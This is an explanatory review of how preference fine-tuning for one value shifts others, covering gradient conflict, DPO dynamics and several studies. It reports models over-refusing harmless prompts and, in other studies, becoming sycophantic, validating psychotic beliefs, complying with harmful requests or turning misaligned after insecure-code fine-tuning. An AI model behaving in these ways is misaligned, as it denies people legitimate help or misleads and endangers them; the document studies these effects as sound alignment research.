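# Gradient interference and entangled values in preference fine-tuning

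## What does it mean to say that gradients explain entangled values?

Training a language model to show more of one quality often changes other qualities unintentionally. Making a chatbot warmer, for instance, may also make it more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Gradient interference is one proposed explanation. The idea comes from multi-task learning, where a single network learns several tasks at once. A training step for one task changes numbers inside the network that the other tasks also depend on, so it can help or harm them. Researchers have developed ways to measure how much two tasks conflict and to alter the training step when they do. It is less clear whether any of this applies to the values of a language model, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

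### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text and gives out a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly at something and low when it does well. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that one number went up a little. A gradient step moves each parameter a short distance against its slope:

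$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times, usually on a new small batch of examples. The rule makes no exception for parameters that also matter for something else, so training that changes the tone of an answer can also change parameters that affect its accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning applies this rule to a model already trained on a huge body of text. The developer collects examples of good responses, and the loss is low when the model gives high probability to each token of an example, given the tokens before it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the main purpose of supervised fine-tuning as teaching the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text.

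Preference fine-tuning usually comes next, and it uses judgments about which of two responses is better. Lambert points out that this gives the model examples of what to avoid, which imitation lacks. The older method is reinforcement learning on a reward. A second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score responses, so that the response people preferred tends to score higher. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes the objective as the average reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy of itself. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. Rewards can also come from a program that checks the answer,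 as in mathematics or coding.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective, work out what its best solution looks like, and rearrange the result so that the language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. That leaves a loss that one can compute directly from a set of preference pairs. It rests on a score for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

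$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy. The score is above zero when the response has become more likely than it was under the reference, and below zero when it has become less likely. The loss depends on the gap between the score of the chosen response, $y_w$, and that of the rejected one, $y_l$:

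$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the first step, the model is usually identical to the reference, so both scores are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight for every pair. Later, the weights shrink towards zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and grow for pairs it still ranks incorrectly. The formula has no term for honesty or warmth, and whatever distinguishes the two responses feeds into the gradient.

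### Values and spillover

In this research, a value is a disposition visible in what a model writes. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, use the word for behavioural traits that a model's outputs can express, such as honesty, empathy or curiosity, and make no claim that the model believes anything. They argue that psychologists' questionnaires suit their purpose badly because the surveys presume an agent with coherent preferences about the world. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, do borrow a scheme from psychology, Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, but they are equally cautious about inferring anything beyond the model's answers. They say that only judgments about particular situations can be observed.

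A spillover is a change, in either direction, in a value that the training did not target. For example, it is a spillover if training for empathy makes a model more honest. Chen and Shen count any unintended change as a drawback, even a welcome one, because the designer has lost some control over the result.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models of very different sizes on the rewritten responses. On four sets of factual questions, the warm models' chance of a wrong answer was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken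 belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. Researchers call this readiness to agree with the user sycophancy.

Fine-tuning alone does not seem to explain the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also scored about the same as the originals on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest model scored lower on one of them. The warm style included validating language, so even in this example it is a little unclear where the target ends and the spillover begins. Still, the instructions for the warm rewrites were to keep the facts unchanged, and the models trained on those rewrites got more facts wrong.

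### Where the idea comes from

The gradient explanation is older than this evidence. It arose because a network that learns related tasks together often does worse than separate networks, even though the tasks' shared structure should reduce the data it needs. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) described this problem for reinforcement learning in *Distral*, where they noted that training on several tasks could make learning unstable and sometimes less efficient than training on one. They thought it likely that gradients from the other tasks acted as noise. They also suspected that differences in reward scale can let one task dominate the shared network.

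In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) made the suspicion measurable. In one test on ten simulated robot manipulation tasks, a single network trained in the standard way could not learn half of the skills, while separate networks eventually learned all ten. The researchers attributed this to conflicting gradients. Two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict when their dot product is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. A small enough gradient descent step on one loss then raises the other. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction.

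Yu and colleagues attached more conditions to their diagnosis than its later reputation suggests. They wrote that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, since the average of the two is still the correct descent direction for the combined loss. They hypothesized that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than expected from its slope and hurts the other task more. Their proposed remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before the update.

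Interference and gradient conflict are therefore different. Interference occurs when training on one objective makes the model worse at another, whatever the cause. Gradient conflict is a measured quantity that may explain why this happens. A model can show interference with little measured conflict, for example because a shared network is too small to learn all the objectives well.

### Joint training and single-value training

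People speak of conflicting gradients in two different situations. The first is joint training, where a developer trains on several objectives together, such as one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each objective has its own gradient, and the update combines them, most simply by adding them. When the gradients conflict, each cancels part of the other. This is ordinary multi-task learning, applied to values instead of tasks such as robot skills.

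The warmth experiment, by contrast, used single-value training, in which the only loss is for one target value. No gradient for accuracy or honesty entered any update, so the warmth gradient had neither to conflict with. Arora and colleagues also used single-value training, with DPO. They assembled preference pairs for fifteen values and trained a separate copy of each starting model on each value. A model trained on the honesty pairs, for example, had no separate loss for empathy. Even so, other values shifted along with the target.

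A researcher can still compute an honesty gradient in such a case by writing down a loss that is low when the model answers honestly, gathering some examples, and taking the loss's gradient at the current parameters. If the result has a negative dot product with the warmth gradient, then a small enough gradient step for warmth will increase the honesty loss. But the researcher chose the examples, and a different set would give a somewhat different honesty gradient. The honesty gradient was also not used in training, so it would be wrong to say that the two gradients "competed."

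The difference also matters for remedies. PCGrad needs at least two gradients as input. With only one, it has nothing to correct until somebody decides which other values to protect and finds data for each of them. Yu and colleagues distinguish their problem from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and new steps can damage old skills. Single-value training looks more like continual learning, with the added difficulty that there may never have been a training set for the model's honesty.

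Ordinary preference data fall somewhere in between. Arora and colleagues pooled four widely used datasets and had a language model tag the values in every response. In pairs where exactly one response expressed honesty, that response was chosen 14,286 times and rejected 17,197 times. DPO on that pool has a single loss, but some pairs would seem to push the model toward expressing honesty and others away from it. Training on the whole pool would therefore involve something like a conflict over honesty, even if the developer never thought of honesty as an objective.

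### Describing, predicting and removing a spillover

The statement that gradients explain entangled values can mean three things. The weakest claim is that gradients describe the spillover after the fact. A stronger claim is that gradients measured before training predict it. The strongest is that changing the gradients removes it. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next, so each result has to be judged against the claim it tests.

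As a description, the claim that gradients explain entangled values is in one sense trivially true. Fine-tuning changes the parameters only through steps built from gradients, so any change in a model's honesty is the accumulated effect of those steps. The claim is more informative when it identifies a pattern, for instance that the values whose gradients aligned most closely with the warmth gradient also moved the most. Even a good fit can leave the cause of the change unexplained. The research write-up *Where do LLM values come from* (July 2026) gives an example from Olmo, a model whose training data are public. After DPO, Olmo had learned to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. A method that scores training examples by their influence ranked highest a pair that favoured complying over refusing, which makes sense. But the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusing, and the scores could not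 explain why pairs like it had not had the stronger effect. Every behaviour has a most influential example, whatever the real cause. This method compares the model's internal activations rather than its parameter gradients, but the objection applies to both.

When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm, without any training, accuracy could still fall, though by less and not as consistently as after fine-tuning. Training steps alone cannot explain this. At least part of the link between warmth and error seems to exist before fine-tuning, and gradients may reflect that link without having created it.

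A stricter test is to predict the shifts in values before training. The researcher measures gradients on the untouched model, records which values should rise and which should fall, then trains the model and checks. *Where do LLM values come from* argues for this kind of test because a person who can predict what a dataset will teach probably understands why it teaches it. A fair test also needs a simple baseline, such as comparing the training texts with texts that express each value. If that comparison predicts the shifts equally well, the gradients have added nothing. Gradients might predict poorly because they give the slope only at the starting point, and fine-tuning takes many steps away from it.

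To show removal, somebody has to intervene by cutting the part that harms honesty out of the update for warmth. The resulting model must be as warm as the full update would have made it, and no less honest than before. The warmth requirement matters because lowering the learning rate will usually shrink a spillover too, by changing the model less in every respect. Chen and Shen control for this by dividing the average shift in each non-target value by the gain on the target, so a method that halves both shows no improvement.

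Even if gradient surgery clearly reduced an unwanted behaviour, the cause would remain somewhat uncertain. Removing the offending training examples and retraining can also reduce the behaviour, and better examples might too; Ibrahim and colleagues suggest examples of warm but honest disagreement. Both methods change the gradients only by changing the training data. If they work as well as gradient surgery, the data may have been the cause.

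## How much do other values move when one is trained?

Any explanation of entangled values, whether based on gradients or on training data, has to fit the shifts researchers have measured. Most of these measurements come from four studies, which differ in what counts as a value and how to train for one. In three of the studies, some of the figures do not match the text.

### Fifteen values, one at a time

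The DPO experiment by Arora and colleagues covered fifteen values, including empathy, honesty, fairness, humor, engagement, deception and violence. The training set for each value contained the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it. If the original dataset had marked that response as rejected, the researchers swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value. The sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. The eight starting models came from three families (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo) and had 8 to 13 billion parameters. Three were base models, which had only learned to continue text, and five had already been through supervised or preference fine-tuning.

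The researchers then gave every model 6,360 writing requests about 212 political issues, and another language model listed the values it found in each answer. Related values tended to appear together. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency, and those trained for justice expressed fairness.

It is less clear how much of this is spillover from training, because the co-occurrence results come from models that had both the DPO training and a system prompt telling them to express the value. For most of the models, these results mainly show the effect of the prompt. The five models with earlier fine-tuning expressed the target value in about 3% of answers to begin with, about 4% after training alone, and between 16% and 54% with the prompt alone, depending on the model. Adding the training to the prompt raised the figure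 by another three to six points. Only the base models changed much with training alone, going from under 2% to between 5% and 11%.

The results also rank the most common values rather than measure change. Empathy is among the base models' top five for thirteen of the fifteen targets, which suggests that these models express a lot of empathy on political topics regardless of the training target. The same caution applies to the finding that inducing a value sometimes brings out a contrasting one. When Arora and colleagues trained and prompted the already fine-tuned models for deception, the most common values were transparency and accountability, and for violence they were respect and understanding. But neither deception nor violence made the top five in those models, and the researchers think that earlier safety training took precedence. This looks more like a failure to induce the target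 value than evidence that inducing deception also increases transparency.

The effects on safety are easier to interpret because the comparison is with the original model. Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions, again with both training and prompting, and counted refusals. Refusals rose for empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell for deception and violence. They fell most for creativity, which is not usually considered a dangerous value. A plausible reason is that a model pushed to be inventive treats a harmful request as a creative task, but the experiment did not test this.

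The models also used more human-like language. On a benchmark of fourteen behaviours, such as claiming emotions or a personal history, training on any of the fifteen values made the models more empathetic and more validating, meaning more likely to affirm the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate. Models trained for humor sometimes claimed to have a physical body. Arora and colleagues take the rise in validation as a sign of sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment on warm models by Ibrahim and colleagues, who checked whether a model would agree with a user's factual mistake. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell for some models and rose for others.

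The labels also add some noise. Human annotators who checked samples of the training sets found the intended value in about 77% of responses overall, but in only 38% of those in the empathy set. The researchers attribute the lower figure to people expecting empathy from a chatbot and so marking it only when it is unusually strong.

### The Value Alignment Tax

To measure spillover relative to the gain on the target, Chen and Shen generated 264 everyday scenes set in twelve countries. For each scene they wrote actions that support or violate one of 56 narrow values, which belong to Schwartz's ten broader ones. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale, before and after an intervention. The ratings convert to numbers between −1 and 1, with the sign reversed for actions that violate the value, and averaging them gives a score $E(v)$ for each broad value $v$. The gain is the change in the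 target's score:

$$\text{Gain}(v) = E_{\text{after}}(v) - E_{\text{before}}(v)$$

Let $\delta_s(w)$ be the change in some other value $w$ on sample $s$. The ratio of average shift to gain, which they call the gain-normalized deviation, is then:

$$\tilde\delta_v(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[\delta_s(w)]}{|\text{Gain}(v)|}$$

If training raises security by 0.2 and lowers tradition by 0.05, the deviation for tradition is −0.25. This is close to the measure one would want for comparing spillovers across methods, but Chen and Shen define it and then tabulate a different quantity, which they call coupling.

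Coupling is about whether two values change together from sample to sample. For each pair of values $u$ and $w$, the coupling matrix $R$ holds the rank correlation between their changes:

$$R_{uw} = \rho\big(\delta(u), \delta(w)\big)$$

Two values can both rise on average without being coupled, if they rise on different samples, and they can be strongly coupled while neither average moves. Chen and Shen compute one score for the whole system by squaring all the entries of $R$, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by $\sqrt{10}$, since there are ten values.

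The reported scores cannot come from that formula as written. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten diagonal entries of $R$ are all 1, and they alone bring the score to 1. The published version reports scores between 0.09 and 0.16. The calculation may have left out the diagonal, as the heatmaps do, but that does not fully explain the low scores. Chen and Shen also plot a score for each value in one GPT model, and these run from about 0.25 to 0.55. With the diagonal removed, the system score should fall within the same range. It comes out near 0.13 only if one divides by 10 instead of $\sqrt{10}$. With a divisor of 10, a score of 0.12 means that a typical pair of values has a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, compared with only 0.04 if the divisor was $\sqrt{10}$.

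Even 0.13 may be mostly noise. Each action concerns only one narrow value, so scoring all ten broad values on the same sample presumably requires pooling the actions within a scene. The test set has about 80 scenes, and with that many samples, unrelated quantities show correlations of around 0.11 by chance. Running the same model twice with no intervention and computing the score would be a useful check, but the robustness tests don't include it. They cover changes such as resampling the scenes and swapping one rank correlation for another.

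Results from prompting lend some support to this worry. Chen and Shen steered four models toward or away from a value by showing them two, four or eight example decisions. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, eight examples shifted hedonism by 0.83, with a coupling score of 0.13. In GPT-4o-mini, four examples shifted it by only 0.02, with a coupling score of 0.14. Chen and Shen stress that similar gains can come with different coupling. It is at least as striking that very different gains can come with nearly the same coupling, and that coupling appears even when the model's parameters haven't changed.

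They also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for strengthening security and suppressing power, hedonism and stimulation in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A positive gain means a change in the intended direction, and the figures are averages over each run's saved checkpoints.

| Target | DPO gain | DPO coupling | SFT gain | SFT coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
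| Power | 0.093 | 0.135 | −0.011 | 0.118 |
| Security | −0.148 | 0.121 | −0.118 | 0.101 |
| Stimulation | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.110 |

Discussing the runs on power, Chen and Shen write that SFT "attains higher gain" with only modest increases in coupling, while DPO increases coupling more for comparable or higher gains. In those runs, however, the best SFT checkpoint reached a gain of only 0.029, compared with 0.125 for the best DPO checkpoint. SFT's lower coupling on power therefore counts for little, because SFT hardly changed the target. Stimulation was the only one of the four targets on which SFT achieved a larger positive gain than DPO. On security, both methods moved the model in the wrong direction.

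### How stances drift during training

Bigger shifts appear in work on political and moral opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers repeated the test throughout training to see when stances changed and by how much.

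Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same starting model, trained on the synthetic instructions in Alpaca, became no more neutral, and its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Each dataset leaned the same way as the model trained on it. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. People use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so these shifts count as spillovers. A fairly ordinary explanation is that the models copied the stances in their training data.

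Bhatia and colleagues then trained the resulting models with DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on a reward, used here with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference copy, and it pushes less once the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. The researchers describe the drift on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, as minimal. That seems a little generous, since the largest change in the probability of any stance on three topics was 0.13 for DPO, 0.20 for PPO and 0.27 for SimPO. They argue, sensibly, that the changes were not larger because in most pairs the chosen and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ in tone or length.

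To test that explanation, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supports a position and the other opposes it. This time the methods gave different results. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive response was chosen, and raised opposition by 0.46 when the labels were reversed. The corresponding shifts under SimPO were 0.15 and 0.02. PPO moved no stance by more than 0.08. These are changes in the trained stance, so they provide little evidence about spillover, but they show how much the result can depend on the method when the preference pairs stay the same.

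The researchers attribute the differences to the form of each loss. For example, PPO's penalty holds the model near its starting point, and SimPO's margin removes the incentive to go further. The learning rate could also be part of the reason, since they trained DPO at $10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate they used for PPO and SimPO.

PPO did not always preserve stances, either. In the results for a Llama model first trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did. This result is hard to interpret because Bhatia and colleagues report the same drift magnitudes, to two decimal places, for a Qwen model on all eleven topics. At least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

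### When a trained value makes a model less safe

Arora and colleagues found that training and prompting for well-regarded values mostly made models refuse more. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) got more worrying results in an earlier experiment, reported in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on arguments about social issues to match 154 value profiles, each of which rates the importance of all ten Schwartz values. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes, such as caring only about power, and 140 came from real people in the European Social Survey.

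On average, the trained models produced toxic continuations for 31% of provocative prompts, compared with 17% for the original model. Describing the value profile in the prompt, with no training, left the figure at about 18%, so training seems to matter in this case. The training data were not obviously toxic. An automatic classifier gave only 5 of more than 8,000 texts a toxicity score above 50%, and none above 70%.

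The results on bias are harder to attribute to values. Negative statements about demographic groups rose from 8% to 18%, but they rose to 22% in a model that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned only to summarize dialogues.

They then used regression to ask which values went with which kinds of harmful answer:

- Models that gave more weight to hedonism complied more with requests involving sexual content, child abuse, physical harm and illicit political campaigning.
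- Power went with more hate speech and discrimination, but with less child abuse, illegal activity, physical harm, privacy violation, terrorism and violence.
- Achievement went with less sexual content and less hate speech.
- Self-direction went with more sexual content.
- Universalism, which stands for tolerance and the protection of all people and nature, went with more deception and more political campaigning.

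The text also lists deception among the risks that power reduces, but the heatmap shows no such effect. The significant result is for illegal activity, so the two labels may have been mixed up.

Choi and colleagues match many of these links to findings about people, such as the connection psychologists have drawn between hedonism and delinquency. Some of the matches look like explanations made up afterwards, and chance could account for part of the pattern. The heatmaps in the main text mark 21 links, but ten values and 25 categories of risk make 250 possible links, and about a dozen of those would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none were real.

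A follow-up test makes some of the links more credible. When the researchers told models trained on self-direction to disregard that value, the average harmfulness of their answers to sexual requests fell from 4.10 to 2.45 on a five-point scale. Explicitly telling them to be safe lowered it only to 2.87. The researchers did not try telling the models to disregard an unrelated value, so we can't tell whether it matters which value the models ignore.

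The extreme case of spillover is called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow task, writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The other spillovers in this section mostly connect similar things, such as honesty and transparency, or a neutral dataset and a neutral model. Insecure code and hostile conversation share little vocabulary or subject matter, so surface similarities in the text explain this case less well. The result should be compared with the effect of harmless fine-tuning, ideally on secure code of the same kind, because even fine-tuning on dialogue summaries made Llama 2 more biased.

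### What nobody measured

None of the four studies computed a gradient for a value it was not training, so their results cannot show whether the values that moved most were those whose gradients aligned with the target's, or whether training for creativity made models less safe because its gradient conflicted with that of refusing. The studies also only partly tested simpler explanations. Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances in their datasets with those of the trained models, but Arora and colleagues did not check whether the pairs they selected for honesty also favoured transparency. If the pairs did, DPO was rewarding transparency directly, which would be enough to explain its rise.

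## How does a training step for one objective change another?

The researchers could at least have estimated the effect of a single training step if they had had gradients for the values that moved. A short step changes any smooth loss by an amount that depends on the gradient of that loss, the gradient of the loss being trained on, and the learning rate.

### The first-order rule

Suppose a model trains on objective A, whose loss has gradient $g_A$, and a researcher wants to know what this does to the loss for objective B. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$. Multiplying each slope in $g_B$ by the distance that its parameter moved, and adding up the results, gives the change in B's loss:

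$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The rule is first-order, meaning that it uses only slopes and ignores any curve in the loss.

In a model with two parameters where $g_A = (1, 0)$, $g_B = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the step for A lowers the first parameter by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. A's loss falls by 0.1, and B's loss rises by 0.05 because the dot product of the two gradients is −0.5.

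Single-value training on A harms B, but joint training on the sum of the two losses can improve both. Here the combined gradient is $(0.5, 1)$, and a step against it lowers A's loss by 0.05 and B's by 0.075. Because the two gradients conflict, each objective improves more slowly than it would if trained alone. If B's gradient were four times as long, the combined gradient would be $(-1, 4)$ and a step of the same size would raise A's loss by 0.1.

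An unwanted trait C might have gradient $(0.8, 0.1)$ and a loss that is low when the model shows the trait. If A is warmth, C might be agreeing with users' mistakes. The dot product with $g_A$ is 0.8, so the step for A lowers C's loss by 0.08. Training for A therefore strengthens trait C almost as fast as it strengthens A. Although C is unwanted, its gradient does not conflict with A's, because their dot product is positive.

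A conflict appears only if someone defines "avoid C" as an objective. The simplest way to do this is to flip the sign of C's loss, which gives the gradient $(-0.8, -0.1)$ and a dot product of −0.8. This doesn't change the training step or its effect on the model. The only difference is that a method such as PCGrad would now have a conflict to correct.

Because the rule uses the dot product, the cosine alone shows whether B increases or decreases, but not by how much. Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule with rewards in place of losses, and under simplifying assumptions the dot product becomes a covariance between the two rewards.

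### From one example to another

The same reasoning applies to single examples. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how a gradient step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each logit has its own gradient. When the model trains on example $x_u$, a logit on some other example $x_o$ changes according to the dot products between its gradient and those of the logits on $x_u$. All these dot products together form a matrix $K(x_o, x_u)$, the empirical neural tangent kernel. With $y_u$ as the correct answer for $x_u$, the change in the log-probabilities on $x_o$ is:

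$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, N(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The last factor, $G$, is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the correct answer. $N$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares the process to mechanics, where the gap produces a force that the kernel helps shape before it reaches the other example.

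Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. After a step on an image of a 4, the network gives more probability to "4" for other images of 4s and for images of 9s that resemble the training image. Its predictions for images that look very different hardly change. By the end of training, the network gives extra probability to "9" for images of 4s. In a language model, the kernel also depends on the response, so training on one response makes similar responses to the same prompt somewhat more likely.

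In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the kernel to study a familiar side effect: a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. The kernel between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, measured on 25 of each, was high throughout training.

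This fits the theory, with some reservations. Lu and colleagues looked only at the first token of the response and reduced the kernel matrix to its overall size, which measures how strongly one prompt affects another but not whether refusals become more or less likely. They also added an earlier training stage that pushed the model's internal activations for the two kinds of prompt apart, and over-refusal fell with little loss of safety. This result is encouraging, but the added stage also gave the model labelled examples of the distinction it needed to learn, and the harmless prompts came from one of the five benchmarks used to test the model.

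### Entanglement inside DPO

DPO should ideally make the chosen response in each preference pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. These two goals can conflict, and in practice both probabilities often rise or fall together. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attribute this to overlap between the two responses' gradients, which they call gradient entanglement, in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

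Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Moving the parameters along one of these gradients makes that response more likely. A DPO step moves them by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the weight of the pair. The first-order rule then gives:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

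$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\right)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $C\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The gap between the two responses therefore grows, and the loss falls, whatever happens to each response separately. There are three possible outcomes:

| Dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
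|---|---|---|
| No larger than either squared length | Rises | Falls |
| Between $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Between $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 2 and the squared lengths are 1 and 5. The log-probability of the chosen response falls by $C$ and that of the rejected one falls by $3C$. If the two gradients are swapped, both log-probabilities rise. When the chosen response is a good answer and the rejected one is unsafe, either outcome could be a problem, because the first makes the good answer less likely and the second makes the unsafe one more likely.

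The chosen and rejected responses can become more or less likely together only if their gradients differ in length as well as overlap, because the dot product of two equally long vectors can't exceed their squared length. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response usually had the longer gradient, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall. One remedy they suggest is to divide each gradient by its length, which to first order raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

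Researchers have traced much of the overlap between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses to tokens that the two responses share. To test this, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the shared words pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

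However, the exact conditions did not predict the fall. Yuan and colleagues report that the dot products in the tests with shared endings stayed within the range where the chosen response should have become more likely. They suspect the first-order approximation was too loose. If so, the rule failed on a small model with responses of only a few words, which is reason to doubt that it can predict changes in something as diffuse as honesty.

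Ren and Sutherland give another reason why the chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely, softmax moves most of the freed probability to the token that was already most likely, and nearly all the others lose probability. In their DPO runs, every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen one. When both responses in a pair become less likely, some response outside the pair must become more likely, and the preference data do not determine which values it will express.

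### Small cosines, noisy estimates and the choice of loss

Cosines between gradients in large models are often close to zero. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.00003 for a billion parameters. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary fine-tuning examples push a safety-trained model back toward its pretrained version. The cosines across all parameters were only about 0.006, even when there were significant correlations in the data.

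A cosine of 0.006 is about 200 times the $1/\sqrt{d}$ expected from random directions. *Architecture-driven Shift* (2026) argues that in wide layers any clearly nonzero cosine mostly reflects a real relation between the tasks, though the proof assumes a particular split between signal and noise. But real gradients tend to concentrate in far fewer directions than there are parameters, so $1/\sqrt{d}$ is probably too low a baseline. The cosine between the target's gradient and that of some unrelated text would be a fairer comparison.

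Bach and colleagues responded by measuring only the parameters that alignment training had changed most. They took the difference $r = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}$, selected the set $I$ of the $k = 1000$ parameters with the largest differences in one part of the model, and computed the cosine there:

$$\text{TopK-Cosine}(g, r) = \frac{g_I \cdot r_I}{\lVert g_I \rVert\,\lVert r_I \rVert}$$

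In one last-layer component of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the value averaged 0.119 for examples with long gradients and 0.104 for those with medium ones. In the middle layers, it averaged −0.004 for both groups. The difference was smaller for Llama, where the averages were 0.104 and 0.102 in a different last-layer component.

The top-k version gives larger values, but they aren't necessarily more informative. When Bach and colleagues compared it with the ordinary cosine on the same component, the average for long-gradient examples rose from 0.029 to 0.119, while the reported correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Some of the smaller values also mean little, since random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.03. Training steps go against the gradient, so a positive cosine between $g$ and $r$ means the step moves the model away from its pretrained version. Puzzlingly,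 Bach and colleagues interpret it as a move toward that version, which would be right only if $g$ were the update instead of the gradient.

Sampling adds another error, because a researcher has to estimate the gradient from a limited set of honest answers. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), gradients from 200 examples of a task had an average cosine of 0.847 with gradients from 1,000 examples of the same task. Independent errors of that size in two gradients would shrink a true cosine of −0.5 to about −0.36. Training batches are often smaller than 200 examples, so conflict measured on a single batch can be much further off.

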